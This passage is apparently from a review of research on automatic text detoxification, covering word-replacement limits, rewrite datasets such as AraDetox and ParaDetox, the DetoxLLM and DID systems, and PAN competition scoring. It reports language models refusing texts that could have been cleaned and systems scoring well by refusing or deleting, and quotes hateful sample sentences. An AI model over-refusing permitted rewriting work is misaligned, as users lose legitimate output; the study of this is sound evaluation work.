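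Both errors occur because the editor does not judge the claim itself, which is necessary to tell a fair complaint from a slander. A sentence such as "The minister is a clown who has wrecked the schools" contains an insult and a criticism, and the criticism is negative without being toxic. An editor that goes only by offensive words keeps every negative claim, whether it is a fair complaint about a minister or a slander against a people, while one that goes by how negative the sentence sounds removes both kinds of claim. Teams in the competition did not have to judge claims this way because the task excluded implicit toxicity. Dang and D'Elia call subtle toxicity just as dangerous, but defend the narrower task as a manageable first step.

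Some of the leftover toxicity in their sample was explicit. In 10 of the 150 Hinglish rewrites (6.7%), the program missed toxicity in sentences that contained several toxic elements. It also failed to recognise "vale pico", a vulgar South American expression for "worthless", and left it in the rewrite. A longer word list would help with these gaps in vocabulary. About 30% of the Amharic rewrites had a different problem, which was that they were ungrammatical or meaningless. A meaningless sentence is not hostile, but it also loses what the writer wanted to say.

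Lai-Lopez and colleagues give similar examples of partial correction. Their program turned "worthless scum like you" into "People like you can't keep vandalizing it". It removed the insult but kept the contemptuous "people like you" and added an accusation of vandalism. The accusation is arguably worse than the insult, because a reader may believe it.

### Offensive words that carry the point

Word replacement also relies on the offensive word being disposable, but it is often the most informative word in the sentence. El-Haj (2026) makes this argument in *AraDetox* about Arabic social media, where offensive expressions often convey stance, criticism and emotion. The animal names are the content of the retort "No, you are the dog, you pig", and deleting them leaves "No, you are the, you". El-Haj suggests rewriting it as "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner", which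 keeps the retort by stating what the insult was meant to convey.

*AraDetox* is a dataset of 10,500 harmful posts with 84,000 rewrites. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote every post in Modern Standard Arabic and in the Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian dialects. The models were instructed to preserve the post's meaning, target, stance and criticism, and to remove insults, threats, dehumanising language and discriminatory expressions. A rewrite can do both for many posts, but when the discriminatory claim is the post's meaning, the model has to break one of the two instructions.

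In the published examples, models resolve this in different ways. One post calls atheists cattle. GPT-5's Gulf version replaces the animal comparison with the opinion that atheists' thinking is shallow, which is civil in wording but still generalises about the whole group. Its Modern Standard version has the writer believe that *some* atheists argue illogically about these issues. The word "some" makes this version much less hostile because it withdraws the claim about the whole group, but it also makes it less faithful, because the original post made no such exception.

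Another post consists of the single word "Donkeys". One rewrite changes it to "people who lack the minimum of awareness and understanding", which is close to a dictionary definition of the insult. Another describes the readers' behaviour as unacceptable and frustrating, which is still a rebuke, but for what they did rather than what they are. A list of offensive words cannot capture this difference, which matters more to the target than whether the wording is rude or polite.

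Three native speakers judged 2,400 of the rewrites, made from 300 posts. They found that the rewrites removed the offence in 87.3% to 92.9% of cases and preserved the meaning in 86.3% to 92.6%, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. These are good results for whole-sentence rewriting by large models. However, the guidelines told annotators to judge whether the rewrite had removed the harmful language in the source, and they could reasonably answer yes for a polite sentence about the shallow thinking of atheists. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the models removed insults than that they removed hostility.

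Negative sentiment mostly remained, at least in the dialect rewrites. Three automatic sentiment classifiers labelled 72% to 75% of the original posts negative, compared with 65% to 74% of the dialect rewrites. El-Haj does not treat this as a failure, because a critical post can be negative without being abusive, and a detoxifier that made every complaint positive would be useless.

### When removing the word is enough

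Replacing words can still work when the words are the whole problem. Lai-Lopez and colleagues' program changed "right f***ing now" to "right now". The sentence lost some force but no content, and it had no target, so no hostility remained. The same is true of the curse at the printer that ruined somebody's homework. For this kind of text, a small edit is better than an ambitious one because each additional change could distort the meaning.

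*ToxiREX* has a separate label for comments that are toxic only because of inappropriate words, such as slurs or name-calling, and have no toxic implication. Annotators who choose it skip the questions about targets and attitudes, since there is nothing to record. A detoxifier could use the same distinction. Removing the offensive words is enough if the remaining sentence makes no hostile claim, demand or threat. Otherwise, the program should rewrite the hostile content, refuse, or pass the text to a person.

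Sometimes an offensive word does not need to be removed. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) point out in *Something Just Like TRuST* that a compliment can contain a swear word, as when someone tells a friend that she is "f***ing beautiful". A platform may still want to delete the word for the sake of younger readers, but that is a rule about manners and has little to do with toxicity.

Simple insults are a less certain case. Lai-Lopez and colleagues count the change from "You're an idiot" to "You're wrong" as a success, and in most arguments it is a fair guess at what the writer wanted to say. But someone who shouts "You're an idiot" at a driver who has just run a red light is not disputing the driver's opinion. Replacing a simple insult works well when it stands for a criticism that the program can infer, and badly when the writer only wanted to hurt someone.

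### How common each kind is

There seems to be no published count of how often stereotypes, threats, milder insults, sarcasm and context-dependent hostility survive token-level editing. Lai-Lopez and colleagues give examples without frequencies. Dang and D'Elia give percentages for a few errors in single languages, but not for implicit hostility. The available counts instead measure how often people find an original text toxic as a whole rather than because of particular words, and they vary widely.

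The lowest estimate comes from online comments collected for a 2021 competition in toxic span detection, where annotators highlighted the toxic words in comments already known to be toxic. According to *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), 8,101 of the 8,629 texts have at least one highlighted passage. The other 528, or 6.1%, have none, and *ToxCCIn* (2021) explains that annotators considered these toxic as a whole. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) gives a more cautious explanation. A majority vote decided which passages counted, so a text could also have none because the annotators had highlighted different words.

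Atil and colleagues got a much higher figure. Their annotators could mark either individual words or the entire sentence as the reason for a toxic label, and they chose the entire sentence in 33% of the marked texts. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, since people who may choose a whole sentence will do so more often than people who have to highlight toxic words. The texts also differ, because Atil and colleagues included machine-written statements from ToxiGen, which contain almost no profanity. Neither figure measures how often an edit would succeed, because a comment can contain both a highlighted insult and a hostile claim.

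Alimova and colleagues came closer to that question by recording how people clean a text. Annotators detoxified 701 toxic Tatar posts with instructions to change as little as possible and keep the meaning:

| What the annotator did | Posts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted the toxic word and left the rest | 60 | 8.6% |
| Reworded part or all of the sentence | 607 | 86.6% |
| Both | 34 | 4.9% |

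Implicit toxicity alone cannot explain why deletion was rarely enough. The annotators rated 400 of the posts, or 57%, as highly toxic, with explicit profanity and openly offensive language. The other 43% were mostly implicit or indirect. Even if all 60 simple deletions were among the explicit posts, the annotators would have reworded at least part of the sentence in 85% of the explicit posts. However, "reworded" covers everything from one substituted word to a new sentence, so the count doesn't show how often a good one-word replacement would have been enough.

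A program that only deleted listed words from the same 701 posts scored 0.80 out of 1 for non-toxicity on an automatic classifier. People judged deletion alone to be the right edit for fewer than one post in ten. They may have reworded some posts for grammar or meaning, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the classifier accepted many texts that a careful editor would have changed further.

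*ToxiREX* comes closest to breaking down hostile meaning by kind. Across its six languages, annotators assigned an implication to one of five categories 1,460 times. In 54% of cases the implication concerned how the target behaves, in 25% the target's inherent qualities, and in 7% harm to someone. The rest concerned other situations or compared people to something less than human. Schouten and colleagues selected the comments to cover a range of categories, so these percentages do not describe Reddit as a whole. The percentages also describe the original comments, before any detoxification.

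A proper count would need annotators who agree on what they are counting, and for some kinds they barely do. The annotators of *ToxiREX* averaged a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42 on whether a comment was toxic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Among comments that they all considered to have a toxic implication, agreement averaged 0.19 on sarcasm and 0.03 on stereotypes. When the English annotators reviewed a sample of their disagreements, they accepted most of the differing answers as equally correct or as valid readings of the same comment, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement.

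## Texts that cannot be cleaned without changing what they say

A detoxifier must rewrite a toxic text so that it is no longer toxic but still means the same thing. Researchers call a text non-detoxifiable if no rewrite can do both, as with "Foreigners out". Even a more capable language model could not detoxify such a text.

How many texts are non-detoxifiable depends on how much of the meaning has to survive. *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) applies the term to any toxic text that cannot be detoxified without altering its meaning. Read literally, this covers every text that makes a hostile claim, even if the text also contains other content. A looser standard protects only the non-toxic part of the meaning, so a text is non-detoxifiable only if it has no such part. PAN's page for an earlier round of the competition, *Multilingual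 Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), comes close to the looser standard by excluding direct hate towards a group "where no neutral content can be found".

Three invented comments show the difference:

| Comment | Keep all of the meaning | Keep only the non-toxic part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This damn bus is late again." | "This bus is late again." | "This bus is late again." |
| "The bus is late again because Northerners are too lazy to drive it." | Impossible | "The bus is late again." |
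| "Northerners are lazy." | Impossible | Impossible |

The looser standard keeps the complaint about the bus in the second comment, but the writer may have cared more about Northerners. The stricter standard never attributes to the writer something they didn't say, but it gives up on cleaning many comments that contain something useful.

Like El-Haj's instructions, those in Yu and colleagues' prompt conflict when a biased view is the whole message. They told the model to remove biases and discrimination, but also to preserve the "original viewpoint and emotional tone". One of the prompt's examples of a good rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people", which is politely worded but still condemns a whole congregation.

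### How often people give up

The best evidence on how often people find they can't rewrite a toxic text comes from collections of rewrites written by people. For *ParaDetox* (2022), Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite 21,000 toxic English sentences, 7,000 each from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw's collection of online comments. Three workers saw each sentence, and each could click "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason, such as that the text was meaningless, that it wasn't offensive, or that removing the offence would change the meaning. Other workers then checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning and whether they still contained offensive language.

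The pay rules affected the answers. Workers were paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for giving up on a sentence only if at least one other worker also gave up on it. The second rule discouraged workers from skipping sentences out of laziness, but a worker who was the only one to notice a real problem earned nothing for reporting it.

In the end, 12,610 sentences, or 60%, had at least one accepted rewrite. The other 40% includes sentences that couldn't be cleaned, but also harmless sentences, gibberish, and sentences whose rewrites failed a check. The success rate was 71% for Reddit, 66% for Twitter and 44% for Jigsaw. The share of edits that deleted or replaced common swear words followed the same order, at about 28% for Reddit, 22% for Twitter and 3% for Jigsaw. Three sources are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that people can usually clean up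 swearing but often can't clean up hostile claims.

The sentences that every worker gave up on because of toxic content include "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives" and "if by christian you mean hypocrites", and it is hard to see how either could be cleaned. Others look easier. "They simply are too stupid to do otherwise" could become "They don't know any better", and workers accepted that kind of change elsewhere, turning "some idiots" into "some people" in a sentence about national sovereignty. Workers also gave up on "you people complete lack morals", saying it wasn't toxic, though it is plainly an insult. Their judgments therefore show only roughly which sentences can't be cleaned, and partly reflect how hard each worker tried.

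Logacheva and colleagues also removed, by hand, sentences that could not be detoxified from the 671 they set aside for testing. The test therefore leaves out the hardest texts, so detoxifiers' scores on it probably overstate how well they would do on unfiltered comments.

Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, collected rewrites in five more languages. Their definition of toxicity was narrower, covering vulgar and profane language but not deep insults or hatred of a group.

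| Language | Toxic texts | Rewritten | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% |
| English (*ParaDetox*) | 21,000 | 12,610 | 60% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |

The table does not show that German insults are harder to clean than Chinese ones, because the texts were chosen differently. For Chinese, the researchers chose only comments in which one to five listed toxic words made up less than half of the text, which selected comments whose toxicity came from their vocabulary. The German texts came mostly from political arguments on social media, and many had been labelled as hate speech. The annotators also seem to have been working towards the 1,000 rewrites per language that the researchers needed, since the totals for Chinese and Amharic are round numbers.

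A language model's refusal to rewrite a text doesn't necessarily mean the text can't be cleaned. In *LLM in the Loop*, GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of 11,905 hateful posts. A second prompt produced rewrites for 474 of these, and the researchers dropped the remaining 3,629, or 30% of all the posts, as possibly meaningless or "inherently irredeemable". But in a small trial on ordinary *ParaDetox* material, the same model had also refused four of 20 sentences, and the larger GPT-4o refused six. Safety training makes models more likely to refuse toxic input, so some of the 3,629 posts were probably fixable.

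El-Haj, by contrast, treated refusals as errors. If GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to rewrite an Arabic post, it had to try again, so all 10,500 posts ended up with rewrites. Some of the posts may have been impossible to clean faithfully, but the models had no way to report this. Judges later found that roughly one rewrite in ten had lost the meaning.

De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025) found that hate speech labels were also an unreliable guide when they looked for Italian posts that people could rewrite for *DETOXIFY-IT*. Some posts labelled as not hateful were full of swearing, including one that called somebody a legend. Some hateful posts were too extreme to rewrite, including one that wished a woman dead. The researchers used Perspective's scores to discard posts that were too mild or too extreme.

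### Rewriting everything and warning about the rest

DetoxLLM, a program by Khondaker and colleagues, rewrites every text and warns the user if the meaning has changed. A version of the language model LLaMA-2 first explains why the text is toxic and then rewrites it. A second, much smaller model compares the two versions to check whether the meaning has changed.

Both models learned from examples that ChatGPT produced in 2023. Unlike Logacheva and colleagues, Khondaker and colleagues kept texts that no one could rewrite faithfully, paired them with clean texts that meant something else, and labelled the pairs as not equivalent. In one pair, the writer tells someone to catch a nasty illness and die. The rewrite, "I hope you recover from any ailments you may have and find peace", is clean but wishes the person the opposite.

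ChatGPT also produced the labels, and some are doubtful. One pair contains a furious attack on an Indian minister's "pitiful performance" in parliament and a neutral notice that the minister had replied on some bills. Its label is "yes", meaning the two are equivalent, although the notice omits the criticism.

To test the detector, Khondaker and colleagues combined human rewrites from *ParaDetox* with DetoxLLM's rewrites of sentences that the *ParaDetox* workers had given up on. They counted the first group as equivalent and the second as not. The detector was right in 82.73% of cases, against 79.33% for the best general-purpose detector they tried. The test may have been easier than real use, because the *ParaDetox* workers usually changed only a word or two, while DetoxLLM tends to rewrite more heavily. A detector could therefore score well partly based on how much of the wording had changed.

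The warning also covers only one of the two requirements, that the rewrite keep the original meaning. "You people are mistaken and should not be allowed to vote" means nearly the same as the original with "idiots", so even a perfect detector of changes in meaning would give no warning, although the rewrite is still toxic.

Human readers rated DetoxLLM's rewrites higher than those of a model trained on *ParaDetox*. Four fluent English speakers judged rewrites of 200 texts, with two people assigned to each text. They first decided whether the original was detoxifiable. Among the texts that were, 67.50% of DetoxLLM's rewrites were both clean and faithful, compared with 40.63% for the *ParaDetox* model. These percentages are consistent with 160 of the 200 texts being detoxifiable, which would mean that 20% were not.

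For the non-detoxifiable texts, the readers accepted any fluent, clean rewrite based on the original, even if its meaning was different, so they dropped the requirement that makes these texts difficult. DetoxLLM produced 55% less toxic output than the *ParaDetox* model on these texts, which is a real gain in safety. Khondaker and colleagues argue that removing toxicity matters more than avoiding a few alterations.

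They also tested DetoxLLM on implicit toxicity, using statements from ToxiGen that people had rated above 3 out of 5 for toxicity. Two classifiers passed more of DetoxLLM's rewrites than of the *ParaDetox* model's, and an automatic measure of similarity also gave DetoxLLM good marks. (DetoxLLM also did better on insults disguised with symbols.)

The two good results on ToxiGen are hard to reconcile. If a statement is nothing but a stereotype, a rewrite cannot keep its meaning and also be non-toxic. High scores on both measures must come from statements with some neutral content, or from an error in one of the measures. No person judged these rewrites, so the test cannot distinguish the two explanations. Khondaker and colleagues warn that their models can still produce toxic text from implicit input.

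### Deciding whether to rewrite at all

The newest system, DID (Detoxifiability-Aware Detoxification), sorts toxic comments into those to delete and those to rewrite before it rewrites any. Ke, Xie and colleagues present it in *To Paraphrase or Not* (2026). Several of its developers work for Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social platform.

DID uses a general language model with a series of prompts. The first asks whether a comment is worth rewriting, and the answer is no in three cases:

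- **Malicious intent:** the comment is so malicious that no clean version would keep its meaning.
- **Value depletion:** removing the toxicity would also remove the core of the comment.
- **Semantic vacuity:** the comment is spam or gibberish, with nothing to save.

The model also receives a label for the type of toxicity. A harassment label, for instance, suggests that the comment probably can't be fixed. If the model decides to rewrite the comment, it first writes down what the comment means, including any hidden meaning. A toxicity classifier then scores the rewrite. If the score is too high, DID returns to the first question with a record of what went wrong, so it can try a different rewrite or delete the comment.

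In Ke and colleagues' main example, a commenter writes that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that marriage doesn't require a Harvard diploma. The first rewrite, that women "tend to overvalue" such credentials, fails the check. The second passes because it attributes the view to "some individuals" rather than to women. DID therefore used the looser standard, keeping the opinion about marriage but dropping the generalisation about women.

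Ke and colleagues tested DID on 1,000 toxic comments from Xiaohongshu and 1,000 English ones from Jigsaw's collection. They report two rates, which the table gives as percentages in the following order. The paraphrase success rate is the share of detoxifiable comments that the system rewrites successfully. The detoxification success rate covers all comments and also counts correct refusals to rewrite as successes.

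| System | Xiaohongshu | Jigsaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaRCo | 6.2 / 6.2 | 5.4 / 5.4 |
| DetoxLLM | 15.0 / 15.0 | 63.1 / 63.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 47.8 / 47.8 | 79.2 / 79.2 |
| DID with Llama-3.3-70B | 61.95 / 77.4 | 85.59 / 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 45.9 / 45.9 | 57.6 / 57.6 |
| DID with DeepSeek-R1 | 72.98 / 92.3 | 77.6 / 87.1 |

Word replacement failed badly in MaRCo's case, and language can't be the only reason, since MaRCo did just as badly in English. DetoxLLM learned from English examples, which probably explains much of its drop on Chinese comments. Ke and colleagues also blame recent slang.

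The comparison between DID and the plain models is less clear than it looks. A system that never refuses can't earn any credit for refusing, so the second rate favours DID by design. The first rate has a similar problem. Suppose a system refuses r of n comments and produces k rewrites that pass the classifier. If every refusal counts as correct, then

paraphrase success rate = k / (n − r)

detoxification success rate = (k + r) / n

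For DID with Llama on the 1,000 Xiaohongshu comments, r = 406 and k = 368 reproduce both published percentages. Whole numbers fit the other DID results in the table just as well, so Ke and colleagues very likely calculated them this way. On that calculation, DID's 61.95% is a share of the 594 comments it rewrote, while plain Llama's 47.8% is a share of all 1,000. Plain Llama produced 478 rewrites that passed, 110 more than DID's 368.

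The same arithmetic makes it easier to read the ablation, in which Ke and colleagues added DID's parts one at a time, using Llama on the Xiaohongshu comments:

| Version | Refused | Passed | Failed | The two rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama alone | 0 | 478 | 522 | 47.8 / 47.8 |
| With the decision to refuse | 396 | 298 | 306 | 49.34 / 69.4 |
| With the analysis of meaning | 391 | 355 | 254 | 58.29 / 74.6 |
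| With the retry loop | 406 | 368 | 226 | 61.95 / 77.4 |

Writing down the meaning before rewriting clearly helps, since it added 57 successful rewrites and barely changed the number of refusals. The retry loop cut failures by 28, but only 13 of those became successful rewrites. The other 15 became refusals, which also count as successes.

The decision to refuse is the part that matters most here, and the evidence for it is mixed. If DID refused the right comments, the ones it kept should have been much easier to clean. Yet Llama succeeded on 49% of them, barely more than the 48% it managed on everything. Either many of the refused comments were fixable, or the classifier had been passing rewrites that lost the meaning. (Plain Llama got four attempts at each comment, which makes the comparison a rough one.)

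Ke and colleagues compared the decisions with human judgments on a sample of Xiaohongshu comments and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, which is on the same scale as Fleiss's kappa. That agreement is high, but it can't hold for both versions of DID. With DeepSeek-R1, DID refused 715 of the 1,000 comments instead of 406. If the comments were the same, the two versions' decisions differed on at least 309 of them, and the kappa between them can't be higher than 0.43.

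An additional test on *ParaDetox* raises a more serious doubt. DID with DeepSeek-R1 reached 94.30% and 96.80%, which would mean 439 refusals if the test used 1,000 sentences. But people had already written an acceptable clean version of each sentence in *ParaDetox*. If Ke and colleagues used those sentences, DID refused more than two in five texts that people had managed to clean, and the refusals still counted in its favour.

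Ke and colleagues used toxicity classifiers to judge which rewrites succeeded. The classifiers correctly labelled 91% of the Xiaohongshu comments and 94% of the Jigsaw ones, but those were ordinary comments, not rewrites from which a model had removed the obvious signs of toxicity. Neither success rate for the rewrites reflects whether they keep the original meaning, which Ke and colleagues measured separately.

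### Deleting the worst and rewriting the rest

Despite these doubts, the idea behind DID is sound. Ke and colleagues argue that deleting every toxic comment would leave comment sections sparse and drive users away, while rewriting every one would fail on threats and hate speech. A platform that deletes the comments it can't fix and rewrites the rest should do better than one that only deletes or only rewrites, but a system can look successful mainly by deleting a lot.

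With DeepSeek-R1, DID had the highest detoxification success rate of any system on Xiaohongshu comments, at 92.3%. But only 208 of the 1,000 comments would appear in cleaned-up form. DID would delete 715, and the platform would have to delete the 77 failed rewrites too or knowingly publish them. A platform that wants to keep conversations going might reasonably prefer the version with Llama, which scores 77.4% but saves 368 comments. Anyone choosing such a system should therefore ask how many comments it refuses to rewrite and have people check how many of those refusals were necessary.

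Over-removal would affect some people more than others. DID treats every comment it is given as toxic, so it repeats the mistakes of the person or system that flagged the comment, including the tendency to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate. It also processes each comment without the surrounding conversation, so a sarcastic reply to a bigot could easily look malicious.

Deleting too little also does harm, and a bad rewrite can be worse than a deletion. If a platform rewrites a message telling someone to die as a wish for their recovery, and publishes it under the original writer's name, it misleads everyone who reads it. Rewriting a hostile claim in polite words is also harmful, because the platform has made the claim more presentable.

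Showing writers the rewrite before it is posted would avoid some of these problems, since they know which part of the comment mattered. DetoxLLM's explanations could help. Two annotators gave 70% of them the top rating for how convincing they would be to a user, although the annotators had not written the comments themselves. For severe hate speech, De Ruvo and colleagues say the most effective response is often counter-speech, a reasoned reply that argues against the original comment. A reply has the advantage of not misrepresenting what the original comment meant.

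## How detoxification is scored, and what the scores miss

Researchers usually judge a detoxifier on whether its rewrites are non-toxic, keep the original meaning and read naturally. Programs can measure all three with little effort, so most published comparisons rely on automatic scores. But the score for meaning is higher when a rewrite keeps more of what the original said, including the hostile part.

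### Three measures and their product

Non-toxicity is either the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier labels non-toxic or the average probability the classifier assigns to that label. Many papers call this measure "accuracy", although it reflects only the classifier's output.

A language model turns the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers called embeddings, which should be similar when the texts have similar meanings. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 for identical texts and falls as they diverge. Fluency scores come from a model that judges grammar, or from comparing the rewrite with one written by a person, called a reference.

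The joint score J combines the three measures. If N, M and F are the non-toxicity, similarity and fluency of each rewrite, all between 0 and 1, then for n sentences

J = (N₁M₁F₁ + N₂M₂F₂ + … + NₙMₙFₙ) / n

A rewrite has to do reasonably well on every measure, since a zero on any of them makes the whole product zero. Multiplying before averaging also matters. Suppose a program copies one toxic sentence unchanged (0 × 1 × 1) and replaces another with an irrelevant pleasantry (1 × 0 × 1). Both rewrites fail, so J is 0. Averaging first would give 0.5 for non-toxicity, 0.5 for similarity and 1 for fluency, which multiply to a misleading 0.25.

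Here are two rewrites of the earlier example, "You people are idiots and should not be allowed to vote", with invented scores:

| Rewrite | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You people are mistaken and should not be allowed to vote." | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| "I think you are mistaken." | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The word swap scores higher because it keeps the demand. The classifier labels both rewrites non-toxic, so the only large difference between them is in similarity, which the second rewrite loses by dropping the hostile half of the sentence. The second rewrite would score higher only if the classifier gave the word swap a non-toxicity score below about 0.74 (0.60 / 0.81).

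Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels helps a little. In the earlier example, the classifier gave the word swap a toxicity score of 0.31, so its non-toxicity is 0.69 and its J falls to 0.56. If the other rewrite has a toxicity score of 0.05, its J is 0.57. The two scores are then nearly tied, although only the word swap keeps the proposal to take away people's votes.

Dropping similarity from the formula would be worse, since a program could then get a perfect score by answering "Have a nice day" to everything. J should include a measure of how much of the *non-toxic* meaning survives. That requires someone to decide which part of the meaning is toxic, and an embedding of the whole sentence does not separate that part from the rest.

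### High similarity, high toxicity

The same trade-off appears in the tests of DetoxLLM, the program that explains a text's toxicity before rewriting it. Khondaker and colleagues compared 15 models on comments from several platforms. Here are the results for three of them, all built on LLaMA-2 (figures are percentages):

| Model | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
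| LLaMA-2 trained on *ParaDetox* | 73.16 | 84.52 | 98.17 | 60.31 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.94 | 58.05 | 98.42 | 54.82 |
| LLaMA-2 Chat | 97.94 | 20.48 | 99.07 | 19.86 |

A model can have the best J and still leave far more toxicity behind than its rivals. The model trained on *ParaDetox*, the collection of human rewrites, has the best J in the comparison, but the classifier found toxicity in 27% of its rewrites, against 4% for DetoxLLM. Its J is higher because it stays closer to the original wording, as the *ParaDetox* workers usually did. DetoxLLM isn't necessarily the better program, though, because its heavier rewriting may also lose harmless content.

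LLaMA-2 Chat, an ordinary chatbot, has the highest "accuracy" of all 15 models, largely because it refused requests. Khondaker and colleagues report that such models often answered with a stock apology beginning "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request". An apology is non-toxic and grammatical, so it scores well on two of the three measures. It scores poorly only on similarity, which lowers the model's combined score, J, to about a third of DetoxLLM's.

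J does not always separate the models so clearly. On the milder *ParaDetox* test sentences, LLaMA-2 Chat had an average similarity of 56.84% and a J of 52.43%, close to DetoxLLM's 59.49% and 54.53%. An average similarity of 57% could come from moderate rewording throughout, or from a mixture of near-copies and apologies. Anyone comparing detoxifiers should therefore count refusals separately, especially since a refusal may be the right response to some texts.

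### The 2024 competition and its human judges

PAN's TextDetox competition is the largest comparison of detoxifiers. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a round in nine languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. Each language had 600 test sentences. For this task, toxicity meant vulgar or profane language and excluded hateful messages that directly insult people or groups.

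The organisers ran four simple baselines. One copied the input unchanged, one deleted words on a list, and one translated the text into English, detoxified it and translated it back. The fourth was mT5, a multilingual model they trained on examples. Most teams prompted large language models or trained smaller ones. The automatic J measured similarity with a cosine and fluency with ChrF, which counts the short runs of characters that a rewrite shares with the human reference.

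The final ranking came from people, who rated 100 sentences per language from 17 entries and three of the baselines. (No one rated the copies.)

| System | Automatic J | Rank of 35 | Human J | Rank of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmurfCat (trained mT0-XL) | 0.523 | 1 | 0.741 | 2 |
| SomethingAwful (mostly Llama 3 70B) | 0.431 | 6 | 0.774 | 1 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.302 | 24 | 0.560 | 12 |
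| Copying the input | 0.126 | 35 | – | – |

SomethingAwful used a version of Llama 3 modified to suppress refusals, which avoids the problem LLaMA-2 Chat had. SmurfCat generated several candidates for each sentence and chose among them with models that scored non-toxicity and similarity, much as the competition did. Dementieva and colleagues suspected that some teams had tuned their systems to the public measures. SmurfCat had the highest automatic score in German, but people preferred eight other systems, which fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

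Human raters ranked deletion much higher than the automatic metrics did, placing it ahead of eight systems, including the trained mT5. In English, however, deletion had the highest automatic similarity score of any rated system (0.956) and the lowest human one (0.630). Removing a word barely changes a sentence's embedding, even when the word is central to the meaning. People ranked a prompted version of the Chinese chatbot Kimi first in English, with a human J of 0.907 against deletion's 0.470, but its automatic J was 0.408, below deletion's 0.447.

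For the human ratings of toxicity, Dementieva and colleagues showed people the original and the rewrite and asked which was more offensive. A rewrite scored 1 if the original was worse, 0.5 if neither was, and 0 if the rewrite was worse. An average of 0.97 therefore means that people nearly always found the rewrite less offensive than the original, though they may still have found it offensive.

An example from the rating instructions for similarity shows the difference. It pairs an obscene insult to someone called Greenman with the statement that he has "proven to be an unpleasant person". The rewrite is still an insult, but it would get full marks because anyone asked which version is more offensive would choose the original.

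The questions put to human raters make the problem in the voting example worse. Raters answered yes or no to whether the two texts meant something similar, and a rewrite passed on fluency if it read at least as well as the original. "You people are mistaken and should not be allowed to vote" could reasonably get 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. "I think you are mistaken" leaves out the call to deny people the vote, so a strict rater would give it 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. Human judges can correct a classifier's mistakes, but here they were answering a question that did not cover residual toxicity.

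### The 2025 competition and its model judge

The next round kept the nine languages and their test sentences, and added six more languages. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, also explain how they changed all three measures:

- **Non-toxicity:** a rewrite gets 0 if the classifier finds it more toxic than the original, and 1 if it finds it less toxic than the human reference.
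- **Similarity:** the score now combines closeness to the original with closeness to the reference.
- **Fluency:** XCOMET, a model built to grade translations, replaces ChrF and compares the rewrite with both the original and the reference.

Measures that use references reflect some human judgment about what to keep, but they also depend on what the reference writer left in. If the reference writer had cleaned the voting sentence by changing only "idiots", a program that did the same could get full marks for non-toxicity and high marks for similarity.

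The organisers added prompted language models to the baselines, along with a trained mT0 model based on SmurfCat's 2024 system. They also scored 100 rewrites per language with a model judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned from human ratings of earlier competitions. These are the averages for the nine original languages:

| System | Automatic J | Judge's J |
| --- | --- | --- |
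| Human references | 0.854 | 0.822 |
| Dang and D'Elia's Gemma system | 0.685 | 0.798 |
| MetaDetox (prompted DeepSeek) | 0.685 | 0.812 |
| Trained mT0 baseline | 0.675 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.637 | 0.715 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.562 | 0.676 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.536 | 0.558 |
| Copying the input | 0.475 | 0.432 |

Deletion came 18th of 20 systems on both rankings. A program that copies its input unchanged (last row) scores 0.475, more than two thirds of the winning score. In 2024, it scored 0.126 on the same sentences. In Amharic, copying scored 0.461, beating the overall winner's 0.446. The broken Amharic rewrites that Dang and D'Elia found in their sample may partly explain this. Even so, a score of 0.5 on this scale does not mean that a program removes half the toxicity.

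The gap was smaller in the six new languages, which had no parallel training data. The best automatic average was 0.643. Deletion scored 0.510, and prompted o3-mini scored 0.484, barely above copying at 0.482.

Scoring with a model judge changed the ranking most for systems that reword heavily. In English, o3-mini rose from 12th place to a tie for first. The automatic similarity score for its rewrites was 0.768, among the lowest, but the judge's score was 0.995. Cosine similarity can thus be too low for paraphrases that keep the point of a sentence, as well as too high for deletions that remove it.

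The judge was trained on ratings from the relative question about toxicity, so it gives a copied sentence about 0.5 for non-toxicity instead of 0. The instructions that Dementieva and colleagues wrote for model judges also favour edits that stay close to the original. One example treats "Why do you act so bad?" as a faithful version of a question containing an obscene insult. Another marks "They just dont know their stuff" as different in meaning from a remark calling a political party a gang of idiots. The second rewrite turns an insult into a criticism, which a good detoxifier often has to do.

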